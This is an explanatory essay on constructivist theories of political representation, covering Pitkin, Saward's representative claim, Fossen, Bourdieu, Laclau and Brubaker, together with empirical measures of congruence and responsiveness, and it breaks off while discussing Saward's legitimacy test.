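# Constructivist Theories of Political Representation: When Representatives Shape What Their Constituents Want

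## What does it mean to represent people, and why might their preferences not come first?

In political representation, some people speak, decide or act in politics for others. The familiar case is a legislator and the voters of a district, though trade unions, charities and campaigners also claim to speak for people who never elected them. Most accounts start with what voters want and ask whether the representative achieves it. Constructivists hold that representatives help to form the interests and preferences of the people they represent, and sometimes the group itself. They also hold that this can be legitimate, which is harder to defend. Constructivism makes most sense as a reply to an older, more intuitive view.

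### Pitkin, delegates and trustees

That picture owes much to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes her definition of representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A representative must therefore serve people's interest, meaning what is good for them, which may differ from what they want, and must also take their wishes into account. Pitkin thought these wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", but that a representative need not carry out every one. She also thought the represented must be capable of acting and judging for themselves. A parent who makes good decisions for a baby meets the requirement about interest but not the one about responsiveness, because the baby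 cannot yet act and judge for itself.

The two requirements can conflict, and people have long argued about what a representative should do when that happens. A delegate follows constituents' expressed preferences, while a trustee follows his or her own judgment of what is best, often for the whole nation. The encyclopedia associates the delegate view with James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, and the trustee view with Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that their representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin concluded that each side is right about part of what "representation" means. Representatives who only relay instructions aren't really acting, but they must also heed their constituents to be acting for them. She therefore expected that, in good representation, serious conflict between a representative's judgment and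 constituents' preferences would not persist.

Andrew Rehfeld, a later theorist, thinks the labels "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whose good a lawmaker aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how much the prospect of losing office influences her. A lawmaker could care only about her home district (delegate-like), trust only her own judgment about it (trustee-like), and be indifferent to re-election.

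The delegate and the trustee disagree about how much weight their constituents' opinion should carry. For constructivism, what matters is that neither has to ask where that opinion came from.

### The principal–agent model

Economists and political scientists often put the relationship in terms borrowed from employment and contract. The voters are the principals, the people with business to be done, and the representative is the agent they take on to do it. Events come in a fixed order:

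1. Voters have preferences.
2. They elect someone, which authorizes that person to act for them.
3. The representative acts.
4. At the next election voters compare the actions with their preferences, and keep or dismiss the representative.

The prospect of step 4 is supposed to keep the representative honest at step 3, but it can do this only if the preferences voters bring to step 4 are independent of the representative's efforts. A politician who can change what voters want between elections can also stay in office by doing as he likes and then persuading voters to want what he did.

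Pitkin also wrote that the represented must be "somehow logically prior", and that "the representative must be responsive to him rather than the other way around". Constructivists now routinely reject that remark, according to the philosopher Thomas Fossen in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*. One of them, Michael Saward, thinks it makes the represented look far more settled than they are.

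### Two measurements

Political scientists mostly measure how well representation works in practice by congruence and responsiveness. Congruence is agreement between a policy and majority opinion at one moment. Responsiveness is how much representatives' actions change with constituents' preferences. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, describe congruence as static and responsiveness as dynamic, and Beyer and Hänni (2018), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, treat them as related but distinct lines of research.

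The arithmetic is simple for a yes-or-no vote. Write Y for the legislator's vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y* for the vote a majority of the district would prefer. The legislator scores 1 for congruence if Y = Y*, and 0 otherwise, and a legislature's congruence is the average score of its members. For responsiveness, the researcher takes many votes and fits a line:

Y = α + β × (support in the district) + error

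The slope, β, measures responsiveness. If legislators pay no attention to opinion, β is zero. A positive β means a yes vote becomes more likely as support rises. Researchers can fit the line using many districts at one time or the same places over several years.

Congruence and responsiveness seem as though they should go together, and Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, checked whether they do. Polls rarely cover one specific law in one specific district, so he used referendums. In 23 American states, citizens can petition to put a newly passed law to a popular vote, and the results show each district's opinion on the same law its legislator voted on. He collected 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in ten states. Congruence was 66%, meaning that legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected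 from tossing a coin. Responsiveness was 1.08, meaning that each additional percentage point of public support went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote.

So legislators did represent their constituents to some extent, at least in the delegate's sense, which Matsusaka adopts. (Laws that end up in a referendum are more controversial than most, so the 66% may not apply to ordinary legislation.) But when he compared the two measures across 66 pairings of a law with a legislative chamber, responsiveness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in congruence. North Dakota's senate in 2015 had the highest responsiveness, 6.71, but voted with its districts only 35.6% of the time. Congruence was much higher on laws that voters later approved than on laws they repealed, 79.6% against 48.8%, but responsiveness was lower on the approved laws.

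Matsusaka gives an example in which a perfectly responsive government moves policy away from what citizens want. The minimum wage is $11, and citizens first want $10 but then change their minds and want $11. The government responds to this $1 change by raising the wage to $12, even though the $11 wage already matched what citizens now want.

Matsusaka concludes that congruence is the better measure if representation means doing what constituents would like. That seems right for most purposes. But both measures need a figure for what constituents want, and treat that figure as a standard independent of what the representative does.

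### When the representative moves the standard

Preferences are endogenous when the political process that is supposed to respond to them also helps produce them. The term comes from economics, where it describes a quantity determined within the system under study.

Suppose 40% of a district favours a bill. Its legislator votes for it anyway, then spends a year campaigning for it, by the end of which 55% of the district is in favour. The vote fails the congruence test if it is compared with opinion before the campaign, but passes if it is compared with opinion afterwards. A vote against the bill would have passed at first, but could have failed a year later if someone else had campaigned for the bill equally well.

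Measures of responsiveness have a similar problem. Suppose there are ten such districts, all with support at 40%. Five legislators vote yes and campaign, and support in their districts rises to 55%. The other five vote no and don't campaign, and support stays at 40%. Support was the same in every district when they voted, so it cannot explain why their votes differed. But a researcher who polls the districts a year later will find congruence of 100% and a slope of about 6.7, because the probability of a yes vote goes from 0 to 1 over a 15-point difference in support. The researcher could conclude that all ten legislators followed their voters, even though five of them changed their voters' opinions after voting.

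The election doesn't help either. Under the principal–agent model, the risk of being voted out by the 60% who opposed the bill was supposed to constrain the representative. But by election day, a quarter of those opponents have come to support the bill.

Matsusaka sees this difficulty in his own data, because each referendum came some months after the legislators voted. He cannot rule out that the legislators' votes shifted opinion, but thinks it unlikely, since few citizens know how their representative voted on bills that the press hardly covered. That is a fair answer for a bill on insurance claims but a weaker one for same-sex marriage, which is also in his sample. He adds that the referendum campaign may have changed minds, in which case congruence should mean agreement with the informed preferences people hold after hearing the arguments. That may be right, but calling those preferences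 informed assumes that the campaign did not mislead people, and the referendum results can't show whether it did.

Constituents' preferences are meant to justify what a representative does, but this is circular because the representative's actions have helped shape those preferences. As Fossen summarizes the constructivist argument, preferences that politicians have shaped cannot be an independent benchmark for judging those politicians.

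Earlier campaigns, what the parties had said about similar bills, and existing laws that people had grown used to all helped shape the 40% figure, so we can't assume that it is the real one and the later figure is contaminated. The later figure may be better if the legislator spent the year correcting a widespread mistake about what the bill would cost. But lying about the cost could have produced the same 15-point change, and two polls a year apart would not distinguish between these explanations.

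Researchers expect a democracy to respond to what its citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends heavily on context. The political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) calls the resulting discomfort "the dilemma of democratic competence". She attributes this discomfort to the expectation and does not take the finding as evidence that mass democracy is defective.

How much of Pitkin's account holds up depends on what she meant by "responsive". Disch reads her as requiring influence to run only from constituents to representative, which is impossible if preferences are endogenous. Fossen reads her as making a point about justification: representatives must defend their actions to constituents in terms of the constituents' interests, while constituents owe no such defence in return. This obligation can hold even when the representative helped shape those interests, but it rules out ignoring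 criticism about what they are. The legislator in the example could then count as responsive if she treated objections during her year of campaigning as a reason to reconsider. Fossen's reading seems more useful, whether or not it is exactly what Pitkin meant. It also shifts attention from the 40% and 55% figures to what happened during the campaign.

### Three responses, and the constructivist one

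There are broadly three responses to the circularity. One is to look for a purer preference to measure against, usually people's enlightened interests, meaning what they would take their interests to be with full information and adequate deliberation. If the district would favour the bill under those conditions, the legislator did well, whatever the polls showed at either date. But nobody can poll a fully informed district, so someone has to say what it would want, and politicians are usually the first to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists originally fell back on expressed preferences because they lacked an agreed account of interests that they could apply.

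Another response is to give up on popular control. If opinion follows leaders, a government that follows opinion is to some extent following itself. Elections would still let voters choose between rival teams of rulers and remove bad ones, but nobody would pretend that the people's will directs policy. This position is at least honest, and it has a respectable history in political science, but it offers little basis for criticizing the legislator who reached 55% by lying, so long as she won.

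The remaining option is to judge how the legislator influenced opinion, by asking whether voters could hear the other side, whether they could object, and whether objecting made any difference. Constructivists take this approach but look for the standard in different places. Fossen lists the spirit in which someone represents, whether the constituency gains power from being represented, and the qualities of the wider system. Disch looks to the system and proposes replacing responsiveness with a standard she calls reflexivity.

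Constructivists share the view that the identity, interests or preferences of the represented do not exist ready-made before anyone represents them, and that representing people helps to shape all three. Part of this idea is old. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a people exists only in being represented by its sovereign. Participants in the recent wave of work call it the constructivist turn. The European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR, 2014), in a conference panel description, dated the renewed interest in representation to the 1990s, cited Saward's work of 2006 and 2010 and Disch's article of 2011, and noted that the turn builds to an important extent on empirical findings that preferences are endogenous. Disch, van de Sande and Urbinati (2019) used the name for their edited collection, *The Constructivist Turn in Political Representation*. Wolkenstein and Wratil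 (2025), in *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, have since tried to make the theory usable in quantitative research.

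## What is a representative claim?

Michael Saward supplied much of the vocabulary that constructivists use to describe how a representative shapes the people she speaks for. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he proposed that political scientists study representation as something people claim rather than as a fact that elections produce. He defines a representative claim as a claim to represent the interests of someone or something, or to know what represents those interests. Anyone, including a rock star, can make one. He developed the article into a book of the same title in 2010.

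### What Pitkin left out

Saward reaches this idea by criticizing Pitkin, who divided views of representation into "acting for" and "standing for". A legislator acts for others by doing things on their behalf, while a map or symbol stands for something without having to do anything. Saward argues that this division leaves out anyone who actively makes a picture of the represented. On his reading, Pitkin treated the maker of such a picture as a supplier of information, like a painter whose landscape shows how many trees were in a field.

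Politicians describe their constituents selectively. In *What's going on in representation?*, Saward gives the example of a politician who speaks for "hard-working families", and so emphasizes family over individual status, and work over leisure or health. Someone else could describe the same people as patients or tenants. Saward thinks both delegates and trustees have to "read in" an interpretation of their constituents' interests, because neither can simply observe those interests directly.

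In his view, therefore, voters choose representatives, but representatives also "choose" their constituents by describing them in one way rather than another. The description also helps the person who offers it. A candidate who convinces voters that crime is their main worry can then present her years in the police as a reason to let her speak for them.

Pitkin had noticed that a portrait involves a claim about its sitter, as Fossen points out. So Saward's main objection is that she gave this too little political importance.

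### The five parts of a claim

In Saward's scheme, a maker claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. The subject is whoever or whatever does the representing. The object is an idea of the people or things represented, and the referent is those people or things themselves.

In *Representation*, a chapter on environmental politics, Saward (2006) fills in all five parts of a representative claim for a member of parliament (MP). The table does the same for two more of his cases: the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented people in Africa who had no voice, and Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservative Party into the 2005 general election.

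| Part | An MP | Bono | Michael Howard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The MP | Bono | Howard and his advisers |
| Subject | The MP | Bono | Howard, as party leader |
| Object | The constituency's interests, as she describes them | Africans without a voice | A British people deeply concerned about immigration |
| Referent | The people in her legally defined constituency | The actual people in Africa | The actual British people |
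| Audience | Those constituents | Western politicians and media | British voters |

The MP's claim is so routine that she seldom needs to state it. Saward suggests that people mostly state a claim explicitly when it is new or controversial. Bono stated his explicitly, adding "They haven't asked me to represent them."

The maker and the subject can be different people. A commentator who says that a party understands pensioners is making a claim on the party's behalf. A claim can even go unspoken. A teacher who thinks of herself as representing her students' interests is her own audience, so nobody else has a chance to disagree.

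When an MP addresses the people she claims to speak for, her audience is also her constituency. Bono spoke for people in Africa but addressed politicians and media elsewhere. When a green party claims to protect endangered species, its constituency cannot be an audience.

Object and referent are easy to confuse. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt himself. His chapter on environmental politics gives a less obvious case. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that parliaments include proxy representatives for animals, and he described a species' interests as the conditions for its survival and flourishing. Saward grants that this description sounds reasonable, but Dobson chose it, and the proxies might choose others.

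Howard and his advisers portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, but the claim failed. Saward thinks the vote did not substantially support this portrayal because much of the audience did not accept it. An election is an imprecise test, since some voters may have shared the concern but not wanted Howard. The case still shows why Saward distinguishes making a claim from its reception. He even suggests that "representation" does not exist as such, only claims and their reception.

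### Why claims need familiar material

Saward argues that a successful claim uses "ready-mades", terms and ideas that its audience already recognizes, such as "I am one of you". People who make claims therefore can't invent whatever they like, and even a claim that creates something new has to repeat enough of what its audience knows.

What people recognize depends on where they live. If voters expect politicians to provide for their own supporters, candidates will present themselves as good providers. Electoral law also makes some ideas familiar. Everyone knows what a constituency is and that somebody represents it, which is partly why the MP has so little to explain.

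*Making representations*, Simon Thompson's (2012) commentary on Saward's book, uses votes for women as an example. In some circumstances nobody could conceive of women voting. In others someone could make the claim, but almost everyone would dismiss it as absurd because they believed that fathers and husbands already represented women adequately. In others, people's ideas about the sexes make the claim plausible. Thompson adds that people who make claims can try to reshape these ideas as well as draw on them. Presumably someone has to keep making the absurd-sounding claim before it can become plausible.

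Familiar material is not enough by itself. Immigration was hardly a new subject in British politics in 2005, and Howard's claim still failed.

### Creating an audience, reading back and silencing

Saward thinks claims can affect the people they describe in three ways. The first is audience creation. A claim tells people that they belong to a certain group, that they should accept a certain picture of it, and that they should let the maker speak for them. They may not have thought of themselves as a group before. (The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further and argued that the spokesperson creates the group.)

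Audience members can also dispute the picture or reinterpret it, which Saward calls reading back. His example is the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" Politicians generally try to avoid this by fixing the meaning of what they say, but Saward insists that any claim can be read back.

That is plausible for the MP, whose constituents can hear her, but less so for Bono, because the people he described may never have heard what he said about them. A politician in London who objected would be disputing a description of other people. Saward allows observers as well as audiences to contest a claim, so his statement remains true in principle. In practice, however, the people best placed to correct a description may have no chance to do so.

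The third effect is silencing. A claim can silence the people it describes by replacing their voice with the maker's, or by making their absence from politics look necessary. Saward notes that elites with better access to the means of making claims can use claims as weapons. But he also thinks a claim can help the people it silenced by giving them a public identity from which they can later object. He leaves open whether Bono silenced Africans or drew attention to needs that influential people would otherwise have overlooked, and suggests that Bono may have done both.

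According to Saward, none of this makes a claim good or bad in itself. Whether an audience's acceptance can make a claim legitimate is a further question.

### Acting for someone and portraying someone

Fossen thinks Saward mixes up two meanings of "represent", and uses a trial to separate them:

- The lawyer represents her client before the court.
- In her closing statement, the lawyer represents her client as an innocent bystander.

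In the first sentence, the lawyer acts for her client, which is a relation between two terms: x represents y. In the second, she portrays him in a certain way, which adds a third term: x represents y as z. The x also changes, from the lawyer to her closing statement.

Saward's scheme works for a lawyer acting for a client, where the lawyer is the subject, the client is the object and the court is the audience. It doesn't work for portraying the client as an innocent bystander. If the client is the object, the scheme has no place for "innocent bystander". If "innocent bystander" is the object, the statement no longer seems to be about this particular man. Fossen solves this by adding a characterization to the scheme. The client is the referent, "an innocent bystander" is the characterization, and the object combines them as "the client as an innocent bystander".

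One could object that acting for someone always involves portraying them. When a lawyer cross-examines a witness, she implies that her client has an interest in exposing the witness as untrustworthy. Fossen finds this plausible, but he replies that such portrayal concerns how she carries out her role. The role itself is still a relation between only two people, the lawyer and her client.

The distinction lets us avoid the odd claim in Saward's book that a representative represents "his idea of his constituency". The lawyer represents her client, not her idea of him. Similarly, an MP acts for the people in her district, and she draws on her idea of them when she describes them.

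Saward described the referent as "the thing itself" and as a materially existing group, which critics thought conflicted with constructivism. Thompson argued that Saward needed to claim only that people can give rival accounts of the same thing. Fossen defends the referent on similar grounds, as whatever a claim purports to be about. Literary critics can disagree about Sancho Panza, who exists only in *Don Quixote*, as long as they mean the same Sancho. Likewise, two politicians who offer rival descriptions of "the voters" disagree only if they mean the same voters.

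This makes some sense of Pitkin's remark that the represented are "logically prior". A portrayal has to be about someone, even if it describes them in a new way and they later change to fit it. Fossen imagines a self-conscious king who sees a majestic portrait of himself, gains confidence and begins to carry himself as the portrait shows him. The portrait was already of him before it helped to make him majestic.

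Fossen's political example is a spokesperson for retirees who says that she speaks for the elderly, that they deserve to enjoy the pensions they worked for, and that the government should drop its plan to raise the retirement age. She claims a role, describes a group and argues for a policy on its behalf. An opponent could challenge any one of these without disputing the other two, by asking what entitles her to speak for the elderly, replying that they have already had more than their share, or defending the government's plan.

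Voters may likewise have rejected Howard's picture of a country deeply concerned about immigration, or they may have accepted it but rejected him as the person to act on it. Saward's conclusion that much of the audience did not accept the claim is consistent with both possibilities, and we can't tell from the election result which is right. Reading back can also take different forms. Someone who says "I'm not one of you" denies belonging to the group, whereas someone who says "that's not who we are" accepts membership but rejects the description.

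I would not rely too heavily on the distinction, but it does answer a common complaint about Saward. The political theorist Howard Schweber, whose argument Fossen discusses, worries that the concept of representation loses its meaning if representation is everywhere, because any useful account must limit who counts as a representative. Fossen can agree about the limits, because people constantly portray one another in politics but far fewer of them act for others.

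Fossen makes a related criticism of Saward's later work on "shape-shifting" representatives, who strategically change their persona and policy positions for different constituencies and audiences. Shape-shifting is a way of portraying oneself, and people who represent nobody do it too. A voter may profess loyalty to one party and vote for another. Someone answering a survey may make up a policy position on the spot, which researchers may then record as a preference.

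## Do representatives create the groups they speak for?

Constructivists don't deny that there were elderly people long before the spokesperson in Fossen's example described them and claimed to act for them. The strongest thesis in the collection edited by Disch and colleagues is that groups exist "as agents of democratic politics" only so far as someone represents them. According to this thesis, millions of people over 65 can act as a group to make decisions, bargain with a government or threaten to vote it out only through a representative.

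Hobbes gave an early and stark version of the claim that representatives create the groups they speak for in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a multitude has as many wills as it has members. To become one body, its members hand their power to one man or one assembly, and each accepts that he is the author of whatever that representative does for the common peace and safety. The multitude is united because it has a single representative. Nobody can easily complain, on this account, that the representative misrepresented the people's will, because the people had no single will until the representative supplied one.

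### Bourdieu on delegation

In *Language and Symbolic Power*, Pierre Bourdieu (1991) quotes this passage from Hobbes and traces the idea to thirteenth-century church lawyers. He asks how a delegate comes to have power over the people who gave it to him. The relationship is fairly clear when one person authorizes another to sign a document, but a delegate who holds the powers of a whole crowd is stronger than any one of its members.

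Bourdieu thinks the idea that a spokesperson creates the group is "more or less just as true" as the more obvious idea that the group creates its spokesperson. The spokesperson has authority only because there is a group behind him, and the group would not exist, or "would not exist fully", without him to represent it.

Bourdieu describes delegation as happening in two steps. First, separate individuals, who can speak only for themselves, set up a permanent office with officials, a name, a seal and a rubber stamp. The office can then act in their place. When a few officials of the CGT, a French trade union, visit the president, people say that the CGT went to see him. In the second step, the office appoints the general secretary, so the members no longer choose the person who speaks for them. Bourdieu thinks people notice this second step much less.

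The same process can dispossess the members. They in effect give their delegate open-ended authority, because they often don't know what questions the delegate will have to answer. People with little education or influence depend on delegates most, since their only alternative may be silence.

A delegate can also use the group's authority against its own members, which Bourdieu calls the oracle effect. In a 1983 lecture, when American Pershing nuclear missiles were due to be deployed in Europe, he suggested that nobody would follow him if he told people, as a private individual, to refuse them. The same instruction has the force of an order when it comes from someone who speaks "in the name of the masses". Anyone who disagrees seems to be defying their own group.

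The delegate can do all this sincerely. His interests often largely coincide with those of the members, so he can believe that he has no others. Bourdieu thinks this sincerity helps the process work, and it presumably also makes the process harder to detect.

Bourdieu's most concrete case comes from the protests of May 1968 in France. Bayet, the president of the Société des agrégés, kept speaking for the *agrégés*, teachers who have passed a highly competitive state examination. The society had practically no base, but the press recognized spokespersons and treated everyone else's views as personal opinions. Nobody contradicted Bayet, and Bourdieu observes that having few supporters may protect a spokesman because fewer people can contradict him. Around 20 May, a rival Société des agrégés appeared, with its own general secretary, seal and office.

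Saward insists that an audience can always contest or reinterpret a representative's claim. But in Bourdieu's case, the objectors needed another spokesman to get rid of the first, which suggests that contesting a claim achieves little while people do it on their own.

Bourdieu does not conclude that people should refuse to delegate. He writes that one must always "risk political alienation in order to escape from political alienation". But he thinks this dilemma exists only for dominated groups. Dominant groups generally benefit from things staying as they are, so their members can pursue their interests separately and still get what they want.

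### Laclau on demands and names

In *On Populist Reason*, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau (2005) takes as his basic unit the demand, which is smaller than a group. He wants to explain how "the people" of a populist movement comes into being, and he would be assuming the answer if he began with a ready-made group.

Laclau imagines migrants from the countryside settling in shantytowns outside an industrial city. Some of them ask the local authorities for housing. If the authorities provide it, the matter ends there. If they don't, the migrants may notice that their neighbours have also asked in vain, for water, health care or schools. These requests have little in common except that the same authorities have failed to meet them. He calls the link between them a chain of equivalence, because each request becomes equivalent to the others as an example of what the authorities will not do.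 The residents now see two camps, themselves and the authorities, and their requests begin to turn into claims.

So far they have only a vague feeling of solidarity. To become a people, they need a name or symbol for the whole chain of demands. It can only come from the demands themselves, so one demand has to stand for all of them. The symbols of the Polish trade union Solidarność (Solidarity) first stood for the particular demands of workers in Gdańsk, and later for a much wider opposition to the regime. In Russia in 1917, people expressed grievances that had nothing to do with bread, peace or land by demanding "bread, peace and land".

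Laclau calls such a name an empty signifier. "Empty" is a slight exaggeration, since the name keeps some of its original meaning, and Laclau often says that it only tends towards emptiness. The more demands the name covers, the less information it gives about each one. This explains why populist slogans are vague. A precise slogan would leave out most of the people it was supposed to unite. In *The Main Task of Radical Politics*, Laclau uses "hegemony" for this relationship, in which something particular becomes the name of a whole that it cannot match.

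The name also changes what it describes. Suppose an organizer tells residents that an oligarchy is to blame for the shortage of both housing and schools. Nobody could have inferred this from the residents' requests alone. By adding a common enemy, the organizer gives people who want houses and people who want schools a reason to think of themselves as one side.

Someone else could add a different enemy. In France, the Communist Party long attracted protest votes from people who felt excluded from the political system. After Communism collapsed and the Socialists had come to resemble their Gaullist opponents, many former Communist voters moved to the far-right National Front. According to Laclau, the need to express a division in society had outlasted the left-wing language for expressing it. This is one explanation among several, and voters can also change parties because their opinions on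 policy change. But if Laclau is right, similar discontent could support two very different versions of "the people".

Representatives and the groups they represent influence each other. A representative has to present a group's demand to outsiders and show that it is compatible with the interests of the wider community. Doing so adds something to the demand, which changes how the group sees itself. But the name also has to keep representing the demands in the chain. If it stops doing so, or if the demands are pursued separately, the people will no longer be a single group.

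How much a representative can add depends on who is represented. The representative of an organized interest group that already knows what it wants can add little. People on the margins of society may have no common will until someone represents them.

### A danger or a condition of democracy?

Laclau calls the task of representing marginal people democratic, because without it they would not enter public life at all. Bourdieu also thinks that much the same people, isolated and without a voice, need a representative, but he considers them the easiest for a spokesperson to dispossess.

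Bourdieu and Laclau disagree about how theorists should respond to representatives' role in creating groups. Bourdieu wants to expose the process, because he thinks delegates owe much of their power to people forgetting that they themselves are its source. Laclau thinks exposing it would not reveal a more authentic people, since no people forms without representation. Ernest Barker wrote that a fascist dictator's followers represent their leader's will, when the leader should represent theirs. Laclau replies that influence runs in both directions in all representation, including democratic representation.

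That is a fair reply to Barker, but it doesn't help anyone tell a shantytown organizer from a dictator. Pitkin had proposed asking whether followers have good reasons to accept a leader, rather than what causes them to. Laclau objects that people can give reasons for particular political choices only once they have a political identity, and that they get this identity through representation. His objection seems hasty, because a migrant can have a good reason to want clean water, or to drop a leader who never mentions it, without belonging to "the people".

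Bourdieu is also more helpful on what happens once a group exists. Laclau accepts that a people may acquire demands of its own and give up some of its original ones, but he mostly explains this by how demands and symbols fit together. Bourdieu looks at who runs the group's office and what they stand to gain from it.

### Categories and groups

Neither theory provides a way to tell whether a spokesperson created a group. In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker (2003) offers a helpful distinction. He criticizes "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as solid things with their own interests and purposes.

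A category is a way of classifying people, such as "Croat" or "retired". Brubaker reserves "group" for people who interact, recognize one another as members, feel some solidarity and can act together. A category is at most a possible basis for a group. He also treats "groupness" as a matter of degree. It can rise sharply during a conflict and fall again afterwards, or fail to appear even when political leaders are bitterly divided along ethnic lines and trying hard to produce it.

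Ethnic leaders talk about their groups as if they already existed, and Brubaker, following Bourdieu, thinks this talk can help create them. He doesn't blame the leaders, whose job is to make groups seem solid, but he criticizes researchers who write that "the Serbs" wanted one thing and "the Croats" another, because they are reporting a leader's hopes as fact.

A researcher can use this distinction to test the constructivist thesis. She could measure how much the people in a category interact and act together before and after someone begins to speak for them, and compare the change with that over the same period in a similar category that nobody speaks for. She would have to include spokespeople who failed to mobilize anyone, because in a sample of successes every spokesperson looks like the founder of a group. Brubaker notes that research on ethnicity is biased towards striking cases of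 solidarity, successful mobilization and violence.

The thesis could mean either of two things:

- **Necessity:** no group acts politically unless someone represents it.
- **Sufficiency:** someone who claims to represent a group thereby makes it into one.

A failed appeal counts against the claim that representation is sufficient to create a group, but representation could still be necessary. A group that acted politically when nobody represented it would show that it isn't.

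### Why do some appeals fail?

In *Lisa Jane Disch*, a review of Disch's book *Making Constituencies* (2021), Rubinelli (2023) asks why some conflicts mobilize certain people and leave others unmoved if representation creates all political identities and preferences. Answering that representatives only ever aimed at the people they ended up mobilizing would make every attempt at mobilization succeed by definition. That is implausible, and Rubinelli expects that Disch would reject it too.

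Claiming to speak for a group is not always enough to create one. In a small example, Bayet had a title, a society and press attention, but almost no supporters. Michael Howard's failed appeal over immigration may be a larger example.

Laclau discusses two historical failures that reveal more about the causes. The first is a wave of riots over grain prices in the Paris region in 1775, for which he relies on the historian George Rudé. Nobody directed the riots centrally. People at Magny had heard about a revolt at Pontoise, 17 miles away. At Villemomble, buyers defended their low offers by citing prices they said had been fixed in Paris and Gonesse.

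These crowds had demands and acted on them without any spokesperson for the whole, so they look like a counterexample to the claim that groups need representatives. A constructivist could reply that the crowds were not acting politically, since according to Rudé they targeted only prosperous farmers, grain merchants, millers and bakers, and did not seek redress through political action. The reply has some force, but it comes close to making the thesis true by definition. If only crowds with a common name and programme count as political, we should expect every political crowd to have had someone who supplied them.

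Laclau gives two reasons why the rioters failed. They had not linked their demands to those of other parts of society, so they faced the army, the Church, the government, the urban middle class and the landowning peasants alone. They also had no national language of opposition, because ideas such as popular sovereignty had not yet reached the poor. Riots during the Revolution achieved more once such ideas were circulating. The comparison is only suggestive, since much else had changed in France by then, but it fits the view that representation has less effect on whether hungry people act than on whether they act as part of a larger movement.

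Laclau's second example of failure is Chartism, the British movement of the 1830s and 1840s for political reform and votes for working men. His account follows the historian Gareth Stedman Jones. The Chartists had a language, inherited from earlier British radicals, that set the producers of wealth against idlers who lived off corrupt political power. In the 1830s the government centralized administration and broke up the old structures of local power. This provoked a violent reaction, which should have helped a movement that blamed the state.

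The Chartists could not win back the middle classes, who preferred to seek solutions within existing institutions rather than ally with people they increasingly feared. In the 1840s the state also became less hostile. It passed more humane laws on housing, health and education and interfered less in the market. Chartists had blamed political power for every economic evil, so they found it hard to explain how a corrupt parliament could pass a good law. Trade unions later found that they could gain more by negotiating over specific demands than by confronting the state. In Laclau's terms, the state had broken the chain of equivalence that linked the demands by meeting some of them one at a time.

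Politicians and respectable reformers were no doubt also telling the middle classes who they were, so a constructivist could argue that these rival representatives had done better. But if every failed appeal is explained by a rival's success, no failure can count against the theory. Constructivists would still have to explain why the rivals won, and the answer would probably include the new laws and what the middle classes had to lose.

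### Strong and moderate constructivism

These cases are a serious problem for the strong reading of constructivism, which holds that nothing about a constituency exists before it is represented. They are much less of a problem for the moderate reading, which accepts that people already have needs, grievances, categories and habits, and denies only that these make them a formed group with settled interests. On this reading, an appeal can fail because it doesn't fit what was already there.

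Disch seems to move between the two. Rubinelli finds passages in her book where nothing outside representation explains how constituencies form, and others where representatives "activate" a constituency, which suggests that something already existed to activate. Rubinelli suggests resolving this by saying that preferences and representation shape each other over a long period, in ways that representatives often don't intend, so it becomes hard to say which came first.

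The other theorists mostly take moderate positions in their detailed arguments, even if their more dramatic sentences suggest otherwise. In Brubaker's account, categories exist before groups do. Laclau's migrants lack housing before anyone unites them. Bourdieu (1985), in *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups*, warns sociologists not to mistake a class they have constructed in theory for an "effectively mobilized group". A sociologist may be right that certain people occupy similar positions in society, but those people may never act together.

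The best defence of the strong reading is that earlier politics shaped the material representatives work with. Earlier radicals had taught the Chartists to divide the country into producers and idlers. Governments create many of the categories in which people come to recognize themselves, and Disch argues that policies help to form groups. Each act of representation may therefore build on earlier ones. This is plausible for categories and slogans, but less so for hunger or illness caused by dirty water, which people suffer whether or not anyone has taught them to see it as a political grievance. The defence also weakens the claim that a representative creates her own constituency, because earlier political actors may have done most to form it.

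The moderate reading is a problem for the principal–agent model, in which the principal must exist before the agent, even though it may seem obvious that movements need organizers. If the same discontent can support a left-wing people or a right-wing one, researchers cannot determine which group a representative ought to answer to just by measuring the discontent.

A group's existing demands still rule out some descriptions of it. If a spokesman tells the city authorities that the shantytown mainly wants a football stadium, residents can point to the requests for water and schools that they made before he arrived. Those requests don't settle whether water should come before schools, or whether the residents belong to the same "people" as factory workers across the city. The spokesman has the most influence over questions like these, where the residents have no earlier answer to hold against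 him.

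## Can acceptance justify a claim that shaped the people who accept it?

If the shantytown's residents accept what the spokesman tells the city about their priorities, most people would conclude that he is entitled to speak for them. Saward based a test of legitimacy on this idea in *The Representative Claim* (2010), arguing that a claim to represent people has a measure of democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under suitable conditions. But the spokesman may have talked the residents into the views that lead them to accept him.

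### Saward's test

Nuske (2020) explains in *Who gets to judge?* that Saward's "appropriate constituency" combines the intended constituency, the people the claimant wants to speak for, with the actual constituency, the people who recognize their own interests in the claim. A spokeswoman for retirees may intend to speak for everyone over 65, but some rich retirees may not recognize their interests in what she says, while a worried 60-year-old may feel that she speaks for him.

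The audience can help by discussing a claim and passing it on to the people it describes, but it does not judge the claim. Some readers have taken Saward to mean that it does. Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, treats the audience as the judge and notes that it could include the officials who decide which groups to consult. On that reading, a ministry could make a charity a legitimate representative of the homeless by inviting it to meetings. Saward, in *Liminal representation*, replies that in a democracy constituencies, not audiences, judge claims.

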